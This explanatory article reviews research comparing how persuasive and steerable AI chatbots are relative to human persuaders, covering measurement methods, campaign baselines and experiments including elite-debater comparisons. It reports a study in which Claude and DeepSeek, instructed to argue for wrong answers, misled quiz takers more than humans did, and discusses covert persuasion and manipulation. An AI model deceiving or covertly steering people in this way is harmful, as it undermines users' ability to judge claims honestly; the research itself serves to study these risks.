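# How persuasive and how steerable AI chatbots are, compared with people

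## What it means for a chatbot to be persuasive or steerable

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. It uses a large language model (LLM), which learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

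Persuasiveness is how much a speaker changes a listener's mind. Steerability is how much someone else can change what the speaker says. For a model, this means how much its output on a contested question shifts when someone instructs, trains or otherwise adjusts it to favor a side. People have both properties too, in any combination. For example, a preacher with firm convictions may persuade a whole room but refuse to change the sermon at anyone's request. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was forecasting only persuasiveness when he predicted in 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence.

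Slant is a consistent lean toward one side in what a model says, whatever the cause. It is distinct from both persuasiveness and steerability. A model can pick up an unintended slant from its training text and still be easy to steer the other way.

### One brief, two messengers

Suppose a campaign wants voters to support a new tram line. It writes a one-page brief with its four best arguments and gives it to a canvasser, who goes door to door, and to a chatbot, which texts voters. The canvasser may skip the argument about property values because she finds it distasteful, spend most of her time on air quality because that is why she volunteered, and go home at seven. The chatbot starts every conversation from the same brief, but it may also depart from it if its training leads it to bring up the case against the tram or decline to campaign at all.

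Where voters end up depends on both how persuasive and how steerable the speaker is. A persuasive canvasser who is hard to direct moves voters toward her own views, while a persuasive chatbot that is easy to direct moves them toward the views of the campaign, or of anyone else who can rewrite its instructions. If a persuasive chatbot doesn't follow the campaign's instructions, it moves voters toward whatever views it acquired in training. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a version of this last case, in which suppliers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if rival campaigns had equal access to the best systems.

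Human messengers convey a campaign's message imperfectly. Enos and Hersh, in *Party Activists as Campaign Advertisers*, treat canvassing as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party acts for another but has its own aims. They surveyed workers in Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign and found that the people talking to swing voters were ideologically extreme, demographically unrepresentative and concerned with atypical issues. Chewning, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Campaign Principal-Agent Problems*, interviewed campaign staff and ran experiments on how campaigns choose volunteers. They concluded that campaigns worry more about volunteers shirking than about them going off-message. These studies provide more evidence about who canvasses and what campaigns worry about than about what voters hear at the door.

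### Where a chatbot's behavior comes from

A deployed chatbot gets its behavior from several layers, and different parties control them. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The operator is the business or person that deploys the model to users and writes its standing instructions. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. (OpenAI's own documents confuse matters by using "developer" for outside businesses that build on its models; Anthropic calls those businesses operators.)

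| Layer | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| General training | The model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and picks up facts, styles and opinions with it | The developer, by choosing the text; indirectly, the people who wrote it |
| Post-training | Further training, for instance on example answers and graded attempts, shapes how the model behaves | The developer |
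| System prompt | Standing instructions precede the conversation, normally out of the user's sight | The operator |
| User messages | The user asks, argues, supplies information or gives instructions | The user |
| Memory and custom instructions | The product carries facts and preferences into new conversations | The user, within features that the operator provides |
| Retrieved web pages | The chatbot searches the web and adds what it finds to its input | Whoever wrote the pages, and whoever set up the search |

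General training and post-training change the model itself, meaning the billions of numbers that determine its output. Everything lower in the table is text, which affects replies without changing those numbers. At each turn, the application combines the system prompt, any stored memories, the conversation so far and any retrieved pages into one long input, and the model computes its reply from all of it. An operator can therefore redirect a chatbot for every user at once by editing a sentence, whereas retraining takes computing power and access to the model's internals. Researchers tend to agree that system prompts can meaningfully affect behavior, according to Lawfare.

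Developers write down what they want post-training to achieve. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, says it directly shapes the behavior of Anthropic's models, and it names three parties whose wishes the model must weigh: Anthropic, operators and end users. When those wishes conflict, the model needs an order of precedence. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behavior, the model obeys users and outside businesses except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, gives the ranking as platform, developer, user and then guideline, followed by untrusted data, which the model ignores by default. Ignoring untrusted data guards against web pages with hidden instructions, but it gives less protection against pages that present only one side's facts.

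OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists point of view, along with tone, depth and format, as something users and outside businesses can steer within safety limits. It treats objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match these intentions. To find out how steerable a model is, researchers have to vary one layer and hold the others constant. They ask the model the same contested questions with and without an instruction to favor a side, and measure the difference between the two sets of answers.

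### How researchers measure persuasion

The standard way to measure persuasion is a randomized experiment, and the procedure Hackenburg and colleagues used is typical of the better ones. A participant first rates a policy stance on three items, each scored from 0 to 100, and the average is used as the measure of their attitude. Software then randomly assigns the participant to a persuader or to a comparison group. The participant and their partner write to each other for two to ten turns (a median of six, lasting about 14 minutes), and the participant then rates the stance again. The participant is not told whether the partner is a human or an AI.

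Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything that might affect the result, including age, party loyalty and stubbornness, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the conversation. This holds only if people do not drop out of one group more than the other, so careful studies report how many people left each group.

Studies use a comparison group because ratings drift when people answer the same question twice, and because chatting for a quarter of an hour may change how someone fills in a survey. An active control group accounts for both by having a similar chat on an unrelated topic. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group talked with ChatGPT about something neutral and non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference in post-conversation attitudes between people who talked with a persuader and people who did not, usually measured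 in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

In the tram line example, 400 invented participants are split into two groups that both start at an average agreement of 48. The 200 who talk with the campaign's chatbot finish at 57, and the 200 who chat about gardening finish at 50.

Persuasive effect = (57 − 48) − (50 − 48) = 7 points

Two of the chatbot's nine points would have appeared anyway. In real data the groups rarely start exactly level, so researchers use a regression that adjusts for each person's first rating.

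This effect can't be compared directly with one measured on a seven-point scale, so researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. If answers about the tram have an SD of 28 points, the effect is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25 SD.

If another 200 people talk with the canvasser and move from 48 to 54, her effect is 4 points and the chatbot's advantage over her is 3. Whether that advantage could be due to chance depends on how much individual changes vary. If they have an SD of 15 points, the standard error of a difference between two groups of 200 is √(15²/200 + 15²/200) = 1.5 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either way. The interval around the chatbot's 7-point effect is well above zero, but the one around its 3-point advantage barely excludes zero. Comparing two good persuaders therefore takes many more people than testing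 whether persuasion happened at all, and Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each class of human persuader.

An average shift of 7 points could mean that everyone moved by 7, or that one person in ten moved by 70 and the rest didn't move. It is also based on ratings people give on a screen minutes after the conversation. Researchers have to measure later behavior, such as a vote or a donation some months afterward, separately.

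### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes the usual distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them instead.

A 0 to 100 rating doesn't show whether accurate or false claims changed someone's mind. A voter who moves 7 points because of accurate ridership figures is recorded the same way as one who moves 7 points because of invented figures. To see the difference, researchers have to read the conversations or have software do it. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to pick out the factual claims in every persuader's messages and check them by web search. This method can also measure claim density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, whether or not they are true.

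Persuasion can be overt or covert, whether or not it is accurate. In overt persuasion, the speaker argues openly for a side in a conversation about the issue. In covert persuasion, the speaker promotes a side while discussing something else, without saying so, as when a chatbot helping someone choose a commute keeps mentioning how well the tram would suit them. Covert persuasion is closer to manipulation because the listener may never notice that there is an argument to examine. Many cases fall in between. A one-sided selection of true facts passes Simon's test, as does much ordinary campaigning. A chatbot that argues openly but lets people assume it is human hides what it is, though people can still examine its reasons.

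### What human persuaders usually achieve

Seven points would be an unusually large effect for a campaign advertisement. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 real advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each experiment, some respondents saw campaign advertisements and others saw a car insurance advertisement. The average campaign advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The scale spans four points from end to end, so this is a little over 1 point out of 100. Vote intention moved by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

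Coppock and colleagues found that the effects of advertisements varied little between Democrats, Republicans and independents, between battleground and other states, or between attacking and promotional advertisements. This is evidence against the common reply that small averages hide large effects on the right audience. Persuading people is harder still outside a survey. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that research which isolates one element from the rest of real politics probably overstates what campaigns achieve. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found a small effect when they bought digital advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times and compared actual precinct results.

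*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine new ones on door-to-door canvassing. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on candidate choice in general elections is zero. For contact in the last two months before election day, the earlier experiments suggest that campaigns persuade about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Contact many months earlier did persuade people when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded before the vote. Campaigns also persuaded voters in primaries and ballot measures, where there was no party label to decide their choice.

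The political scientists Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day voters have already heard the arguments they care to retain. They later tested 291 messages on 113,742 people during the 2020 campaign, and the results fit an explanation based on information better than one based on party loyalty alone, according to the abstract in Democracy Chronicles' *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*. If that is right, a persuader's chances depend heavily on telling the listener something new.

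In the best-known success, Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied 56 canvassers in Miami who held conversations of about ten minutes on voters' doorsteps. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different and to connect it with the experience of transgender people. A placebo group had a conversation about recycling. Voters in the first group rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly on a "feeling thermometer", a survey scale of warmth toward a group, and the gain in acceptance was still there three months later. In the first two follow-up surveys, the groups did not differ in their support for an anti-discrimination law. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many respondents did not know the word "transgender". Once the question defined it, support was 0.36 points higher in the first group on a scale from −3 to +3, equal to about 6 points out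 of 100.

The election canvassers failed and the Miami canvassers succeeded, but both talked to people face to face, so conversation alone cannot explain the difference. The election canvassers asked voters to change their choice of candidate, which a party label was already guiding, while the Miami canvassers asked people to reconsider a less settled question. Experiments in which a chatbot argues about a policy are more like the Miami canvassing, so a fair human benchmark for them is closer to 6 or 10 points than to zero. For a chatbot that argues about a presidential candidate, the figures for advertising and election canvassing are a better benchmark.

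Those 10 points also apply only to voters who opened the door. Broockman and Kalla wrote to 68,378 registered voters, got 1,825 to fill in the first survey, and found 501 at home across both groups. Simon expects chatbots to face the same obstacle and thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

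## Experiments comparing AI with ordinary people as persuaders

Early experiments mostly compared AI models with human persuaders who were recruited through online studies and had no training in persuasion. Nearly all the models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them several times, so the results are out of date. In one well-known experiment GPT-4 clearly beat people in debate, which seems to contradict reviews that average many experiments and find that AI and people persuade about equally well.

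### Debates against GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 online debates held between December 2023 and April 2024. The researchers recruited 900 American adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid each about $3.15. Each participant debated one proposition, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. Software assigned the sides at random, so many people argued for a position they did not hold. The two sides wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion in about ten minutes, and participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

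In half of the debates, the opponent could also see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to tailor its arguments to these facts. Human opponents could do the same if they had time.

The headline result compares people who debated this informed GPT-4 with people who debated another person, with no personal information on either side. The first group had 81.2% higher odds of ending in greater agreement with their opponent (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people, because odds are not probabilities. The odds of an outcome are the probability p that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

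Odds = p ÷ (1 − p), and therefore p = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Suppose that 30 of every 100 people who debate a human finish largely in agreement with their opponent. (The 30 is invented.) Their odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.429, and a rise of 81.2% multiplies the odds by 1.812:

New odds = 0.429 × 1.812 = 0.777

New probability = 0.777 ÷ 1.777 = 0.437

If 30 in 100 people reached that level of agreement after debating a human, about 44 would do so after debating GPT-4, an increase of 46%. If only 10 in 100 did so after debating a human, the same rise in odds would bring the number to 17.

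Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where both were equally persuasive, which are common on a five-point scale. This is the same result in another form (1.812 ÷ 2.812).

A simpler regression puts GPT-4's lead at 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or about 9 points out of 100. That is close to the 10 points that the Miami canvassers achieved, but their effect was measured against a placebo conversation, while GPT-4's was measured against other debaters, who did badly. In every condition except the one with the informed GPT-4, participants tended to move away from their opponent and toward the side they had been told to argue. People who spend ten minutes defending a position may talk themselves into it. The experiment had no control group, so it doesn't measure how far GPT-4 moved anyone compared with no debate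 at all.

Without personal information, GPT-4 did not clearly beat people. The odds of agreement were 21.9% higher than with a human opponent, but the confidence interval ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that 200 people who discussed civil policy in Hebrew shifted about as far toward a model as toward a human partner, though the experiment was too small to reliably detect a gap of a few points.

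It is uncertain whether personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 with the information significantly outperformed GPT-4 without it. In *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) traced that claim to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% rise in odds, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, which just includes zero, and they now urge caution about crediting personalization alone. The correction does not affect the comparison with human opponents who lacked the information, including the 81.2% figure.

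The human debaters may have been at a disadvantage because they had limited time to type, and those who received personal information got no extra time to use it. They might also have argued half-heartedly for sides they disagreed with. Salvi and colleagues checked this by looking only at human opponents who believed what they were arguing. GPT-4's advantage remained, although the smaller sample left a very wide interval (6.2% to 367.3%). GPT-4 was also constrained, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. It used more analytical language, while people told more stories and expressed more support and trust.

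Participants recognized GPT-4 as an AI about three-quarters of the time. Those who thought they were facing an AI agreed with it more, perhaps because conceding to a machine hurt their pride less, or because good arguments made them suspect an AI. When the researchers adjusted for these beliefs, most of the effect remained.

### A quiz with truthful and deceptive advisers

The debaters earned their fee whether or not they convinced anyone, and listeners lost nothing by not changing their minds. In February 2025 another group of researchers gave both sides a financial incentive. They recruited 1,242 Americans for a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some quiz takers worked alone. Others chatted about each question with an adviser, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers privately told the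 adviser to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that the advice might not be helpful. The 50 most persuasive human advisers earned a bonus of £10, twice the basic fee, and so did the most accurate quiz takers.

Some questions tested general knowledge. Others paired a true answer with an invented one, such as the Incan civilization and the nonexistent "Shiamesh". A third group asked for forecasts, such as whether the stock market would be higher in two weeks. Advisers knew the correct answer except on the forecasts, where they saw only a recent trend.

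Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when the adviser was human. The effect on their scores depended on whether that answer was correct. People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right.

| Adviser | Correct answers with truthful advice | Correct answers with deceptive advice |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

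Claude's deceptive advice lowered listeners' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, nearly twice as much as people's deceptive advice did. The evidence that Claude is also more persuasive when truthful is weaker. Many of the questions were easy, which left little room for good advice to help. When the researchers excluded the 12 easiest, listeners followed Claude's truthful advice only slightly more often than people's, a difference that chance could explain. Claude's lead in deception remained after the same exclusion.

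In a follow-up, the researchers replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3 and the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek's truthful advice raised accuracy by 8.3 points over working alone, and its deceptive advice lowered it by 17.5. On the questions common to both experiments, DeepSeek persuaded people significantly more often than human advisers did when its advice was deceptive, but not when it was truthful. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the human advisers came from the first experiment, so participants weren't randomly assigned to either a human or DeepSeek. In a 2026 revision, the researchers describe the AI advantage as dependent on context.

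Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. Claude began about 13 points ahead of human advisers and lost roughly a point with each question, while the human advisers held steady. Nearly all of the decline came from deceptive advice. When quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's case for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human adviser made almost no difference. Experiments with a single conversation, such as the debates with GPT-4, can't detect this kind of decline.

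To explain Claude's lead, the researchers measured how confident the advisers' language was by counting "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and hedges such as "maybe". Human advisers hedged about 40% more often than the models, and both models used more maximizers than people did. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into two steps. Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than people, and each additional maximizer per 100 words was associated with about 10 more points of compliance. Multiplying the two gives an estimated effect through maximizers of roughly 1.5 points of compliance.

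That is a modest part of a gap of about 8 points. Length may matter more, since Claude wrote about 70 words per question and human advisers wrote 14. Length alone could account for about 6.5 points, but this estimate is so imprecise that zero is just outside the plausible range on one test and just inside it on another. The evidence for conviction is stronger, though its effect may be smaller. The researchers did not assign confident wording at random, so maximizers may only accompany something else that persuades people. DeepSeek used them more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

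People are also easier to persuade on quiz questions than on politics. Few are very attached to their opinion on what vampire bats eat, and an adviser who knows the answer can help them get it right.

### Averaging the early experiments

The meta-analysis *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. AI was worse than people at changing what participants intended to do, but about equal at changing their perceptions, attitudes and actual behavior.

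This has little bearing on chatbots like Claude. According to Huang's university, CityU in Hong Kong, the "AI" in these experiments included robot journalists, recommendation systems, smart speakers and AI doctors. The paper appeared in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, so few if any of its experiments could have involved a modern chatbot.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, included only studies that directly compared LLMs with human persuaders. This ruled out experiments such as one in which conversations with an LLM reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 16.5 points, but no human tried the same thing. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, describes that experiment. Hölbling and colleagues kept seven of 112 papers, with 17,422 participants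 and 12 separate comparisons. The seven include the debates and the Claude quiz.

The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favor of the models, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, covered eight studies with 20,184 participants and also found no significant difference.

An average close to zero can arise in two ways. Every experiment may have ended in a near tie, or AI may have won some and lost others. If a model beats people by 0.3 SD in one experiment and loses by 0.3 SD in the next, the average is zero and describes neither. Researchers tell the two situations apart by measuring heterogeneity, which is how far the true effects differ between experiments. Results always scatter somewhat because each experiment samples different people. The usual statistic, I², is the share of the total scatter that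 this chance variation can't explain:

I² = variance between true effects ÷ (variance between true effects + sampling variance)

Hölbling and colleagues found an I² of 76% across the 12 comparisons, which means that about three quarters of the variation in results reflects real differences between the experiments. I² would be near zero if all the comparisons had measured the same underlying effect. It does not measure how large the differences are, but a value this high means the average cannot be read as a general law that AI and people are equally persuasive. GPT-4 can have an advantage in debate, and Claude in a quiz, even if the average across experiments is zero.

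Hölbling and colleagues then tested whether the differences between studies could be explained by the model used, the topic (politics, health or something else), or whether the model held a conversation or sent a single message. None of these factors explained a statistically significant share of the variation on its own. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies and left an I² of 36%. In the combined analysis, the models did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages (by 0.49 SD) and on health than on politics (by 0.22 SD). GPT-4 models did better than Claude 3 models (by 0.24 SD).

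The result about conversations is plausible, because in a conversation a model can answer the listener's actual objections. But Hölbling and colleagues warn that the combined analysis may be overfitted, meaning that it matches chance variation in the data, because it estimates six numbers from only 12 comparisons. In this analysis, GPT-3 models, the oldest in the pool, outperform GPT-4 models by 0.22 SD when the other conditions are held constant. For a conversation with Claude in the category that contains the quiz, the published coefficients add up to about −0.07 SD, a slight human advantage, although Claude won the quiz.

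The human side of the comparison also varied, which the three conditions don't account for. Nearly half of the participants in the pool came from two experiments in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which used videos for the human side instead of conversations. The first experiment used a three-minute talk by a teacher, chosen because it had worked unusually well in earlier research, and the second used campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the teacher's talk, immediately and five weeks later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly matched the advertisements, which were very slightly ahead on one measure. If Claude 3 models look weaker than GPT-4 in the pooled analysis, this may be because Claude was mostly compared with polished videos and GPT-4 with hurried volunteers or written stories.

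The studies did not all measure persuasion the same way. Two of the 12 comparisons, both on vaccination messages, used people's ratings of how effective a message seemed. Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings rarely correspond to how much a message changes attitudes.

### How quickly the average went out of date

Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for papers on May 22, 2025. Five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message. The newest model in the comparisons was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

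Earlier experiments had found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos, but within a few months chatbots did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 in August 2025. Conversations with the chatbots raised support for letting immigrants in the country illegally qualify for in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video by a human advocate, and each of the four models beat the video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points. The human video for that issue failed to load, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by taking a figure from the earlier experiments and adjusting it for differences between the samples.

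Better models are one likely reason for the change, but the instructions also differed and the chatbots wrote more. The chatbot wrote a median of 614 words per conversation in August 2025, compared with 281 in the earlier test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These experiments compared chatbots with video advertising, which is not interactive, so they don't show how persuasive a person would be in the same chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison with newer models and found the AI 8.2 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale than 132 randomly recruited laypeople, with a confidence interval from 6.7 to 9.7.

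## Experiments against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues used the 132 laypeople only as a baseline. They mainly wanted to know whether AI could beat people with talent, training and a financial reason to try. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four online experiments, with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 listeners in total. Three measured opinions about British policy, and one measured donations to charity. The researchers preregistered all four, putting their plans for collecting and analyzing the data on record beforehand. They published the results in June 2026 and revised them in November. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the experiments.

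In 2019 an earlier AI system, IBM's Project Debater, lost a debate to Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. Project Debater argued for subsidizing preschool, and Natarajan argued against it. Audience support for Natarajan's side rose from 13% to 30%, while support for Project Debater's side fell from 79% to 62%. Even so, 58% of the audience thought Project Debater had provided more enriching content, and only 20% chose Natarajan. A former competitive debater, writing in *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, thinks Natarajan gave fewer facts but framed and organized them better.

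Researchers later compared LLMs with experts in other formats. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) collected messages from professional political consultants, because earlier comparisons on political issues had relied on crowd workers, whose messages can be poor. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, tested a model against human experts in Oxford-style debates and found that it argued skillfully. But a consultant who writes a message can't answer the reader's objections, and someone who does well in a formal debate won't necessarily change a stranger's mind in a private chat.

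### Who took part

Each listener rated one of ten policy stances and then talked with a persuader who argued for it. Every stance included a drawback. For example, one was to keep the monarchy "even if it costs taxpayers and keeps an unelected head of ...". Others concerned assisted suicide, banning social media for under-16s and a peace deal in which Ukraine would give up territory. To give the human persuaders the best possible chance, the researchers let the debaters vote on which stances they expected to argue most persuasively. The other human persuaders argued for the same ones.

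The experiments used six AI models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released stronger ones. In the policy experiments, the system prompt instructed each model to persuade by supplying information. That approach had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of about 77,000 people by many of the same researchers.

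To find naturally persuasive people, Hackenburg and colleagues first held a four-round elimination tournament in which 1,154 laypeople tried to persuade 2,634 listeners over three weeks. They invited roughly the best tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part. All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations during their careers.

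The four best persuaders in each of these groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive earned £7.50 per conversation. The table gives effects in points out of 100, with 95% confidence intervals. Its last row covers 43 debaters who came back for coaching.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
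|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, prizes, about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice; about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
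| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, prizes, about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice; about 8 paid hours of research; about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 coached elite debaters | £30 an hour, prizes, about £10 per conversation | About 6 weeks' notice; about 16 paid hours of research; about 25 practice conversations | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

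### The size of the AI's lead

The AI's persuasive effect was about 12.9 points, nearly twice that of the canvassers. Elite debaters moved listeners 3.6 points further than random laypeople did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each layperson and debater was, because an average can hide a few exceptional individuals. Each person had only about 8 to 25 conversations, depending on the group, so a few would look exceptional through luck. The researchers therefore pulled each estimate toward the average for that person's group. None of the resulting 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI's average in the same experiments.

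Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by a margin that passes the usual 5% test. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16 such estimates. This is strong evidence that people as persuasive as the AI were very rare or absent in these groups. The evidence about how the debaters compare with each other is weaker. The statistical model showed no variation among them, which could mean that they were equally good or that 18 conversations each were too few to reveal a difference.

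The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among listeners who started out fairly opposed to the stance (8.7 points) than among those who started out fairly favorable (3.7). People who already agree have less room to move, so this doesn't necessarily mean AI is especially good at persuading opponents. The lead was also somewhat larger among listeners who knew less about the issue.

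Between 3.5% and 5% of listeners dropped out after meeting a persuader. In the two experiments with laypeople and debaters, listeners with a human partner dropped out more often. To check whether this difference explained the AI's lead, the researchers used Lee bounds, a method that removes the surplus listeners from the group that kept more. It does so once assuming the surplus listeners were the most persuaded and once assuming they were the least persuaded. The AI kept its lead under both assumptions.

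### Coaching the debaters

People have become better at some board games by studying stronger AI players. To test whether persuaders could also learn from AI, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could read the AI's instructions and practice against it. They could also reread their own earlier conversations, see how much each had changed the listener's view, and check what the AI would have written at any point.

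They imitated the AI to some extent. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped.

The AI's lead over the debaters nevertheless narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 is based only on AI conversations from the debaters' first experiment; the 4.6 in the table includes those from all three policy experiments.) Roughly half of the narrowing came from the debaters' improvement, and the rest came from differences between the AI's results in the two experiments. Eight hours is also a short course for people who averaged nearly nine years in competitive debating.

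### Limiting the AI to human speed and length

The AI had the advantage of writing faster than anyone can type. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote an average of 294 words in less than a second. In the experiment that included coaching, some listeners talked to an AI that had to write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters.

Slowing it down was simple. For each message, software drew a delay from a bell-shaped distribution centered on 92 seconds, with extreme values cut off. Shortening the messages was harder, because models follow word limits only loosely, and some kept overshooting while others undershot. The researchers therefore corrected each model's target every day, using the messages it had already written:

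Next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the average length they wanted by the end, 51 words. M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. Suppose that a model has averaged 61 words after 40% of the sample:

Next target = (51 − 0.40 × 61) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 26.6 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 44 words

If the model then averages 44 words per message, its overall average will be 51. If it overshoots again, averaging 50 words over the next fifth of the sample, its running average becomes about 57 and the next target falls to 41.5. The method matches the debaters' length over the whole experiment, so individual conversations could still be longer or shorter.

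With these limits, the AI's lead disappeared. The difference between the constrained AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The unconstrained AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained one (2.8 to 5.5).

The tie is still a good result for the AI, because its opponents had prepared for weeks and, after coaching, wrote about ten more words per message than the AI's target. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Length probably did, because the platform limited conversations by turns rather than minutes, so replying faster gave persuaders no extra turns.

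The limits make the contest fairer if the question is who makes better use of 50 words. But a campaign choosing between canvassers and a chatbot has no reason to slow the chatbot down, so the unconstrained result is the relevant one for that decision. Spoken conversation would impose its own limit, because nobody can listen to 294 words in a second.

### Whether more claims explain the lead

The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues think this difference accounts for much of the AI's advantage over people.

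The researchers compared average claim density with persuasive effect across 13 conditions, which included the different groups of people and versions of the AI. Claim density explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims went with about the same gain in points. The relationship was about equally close among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone. After adjusting for the number of claims in each conversation, the researchers detected no difference in persuasive effect between humans and an unconstrained AI.

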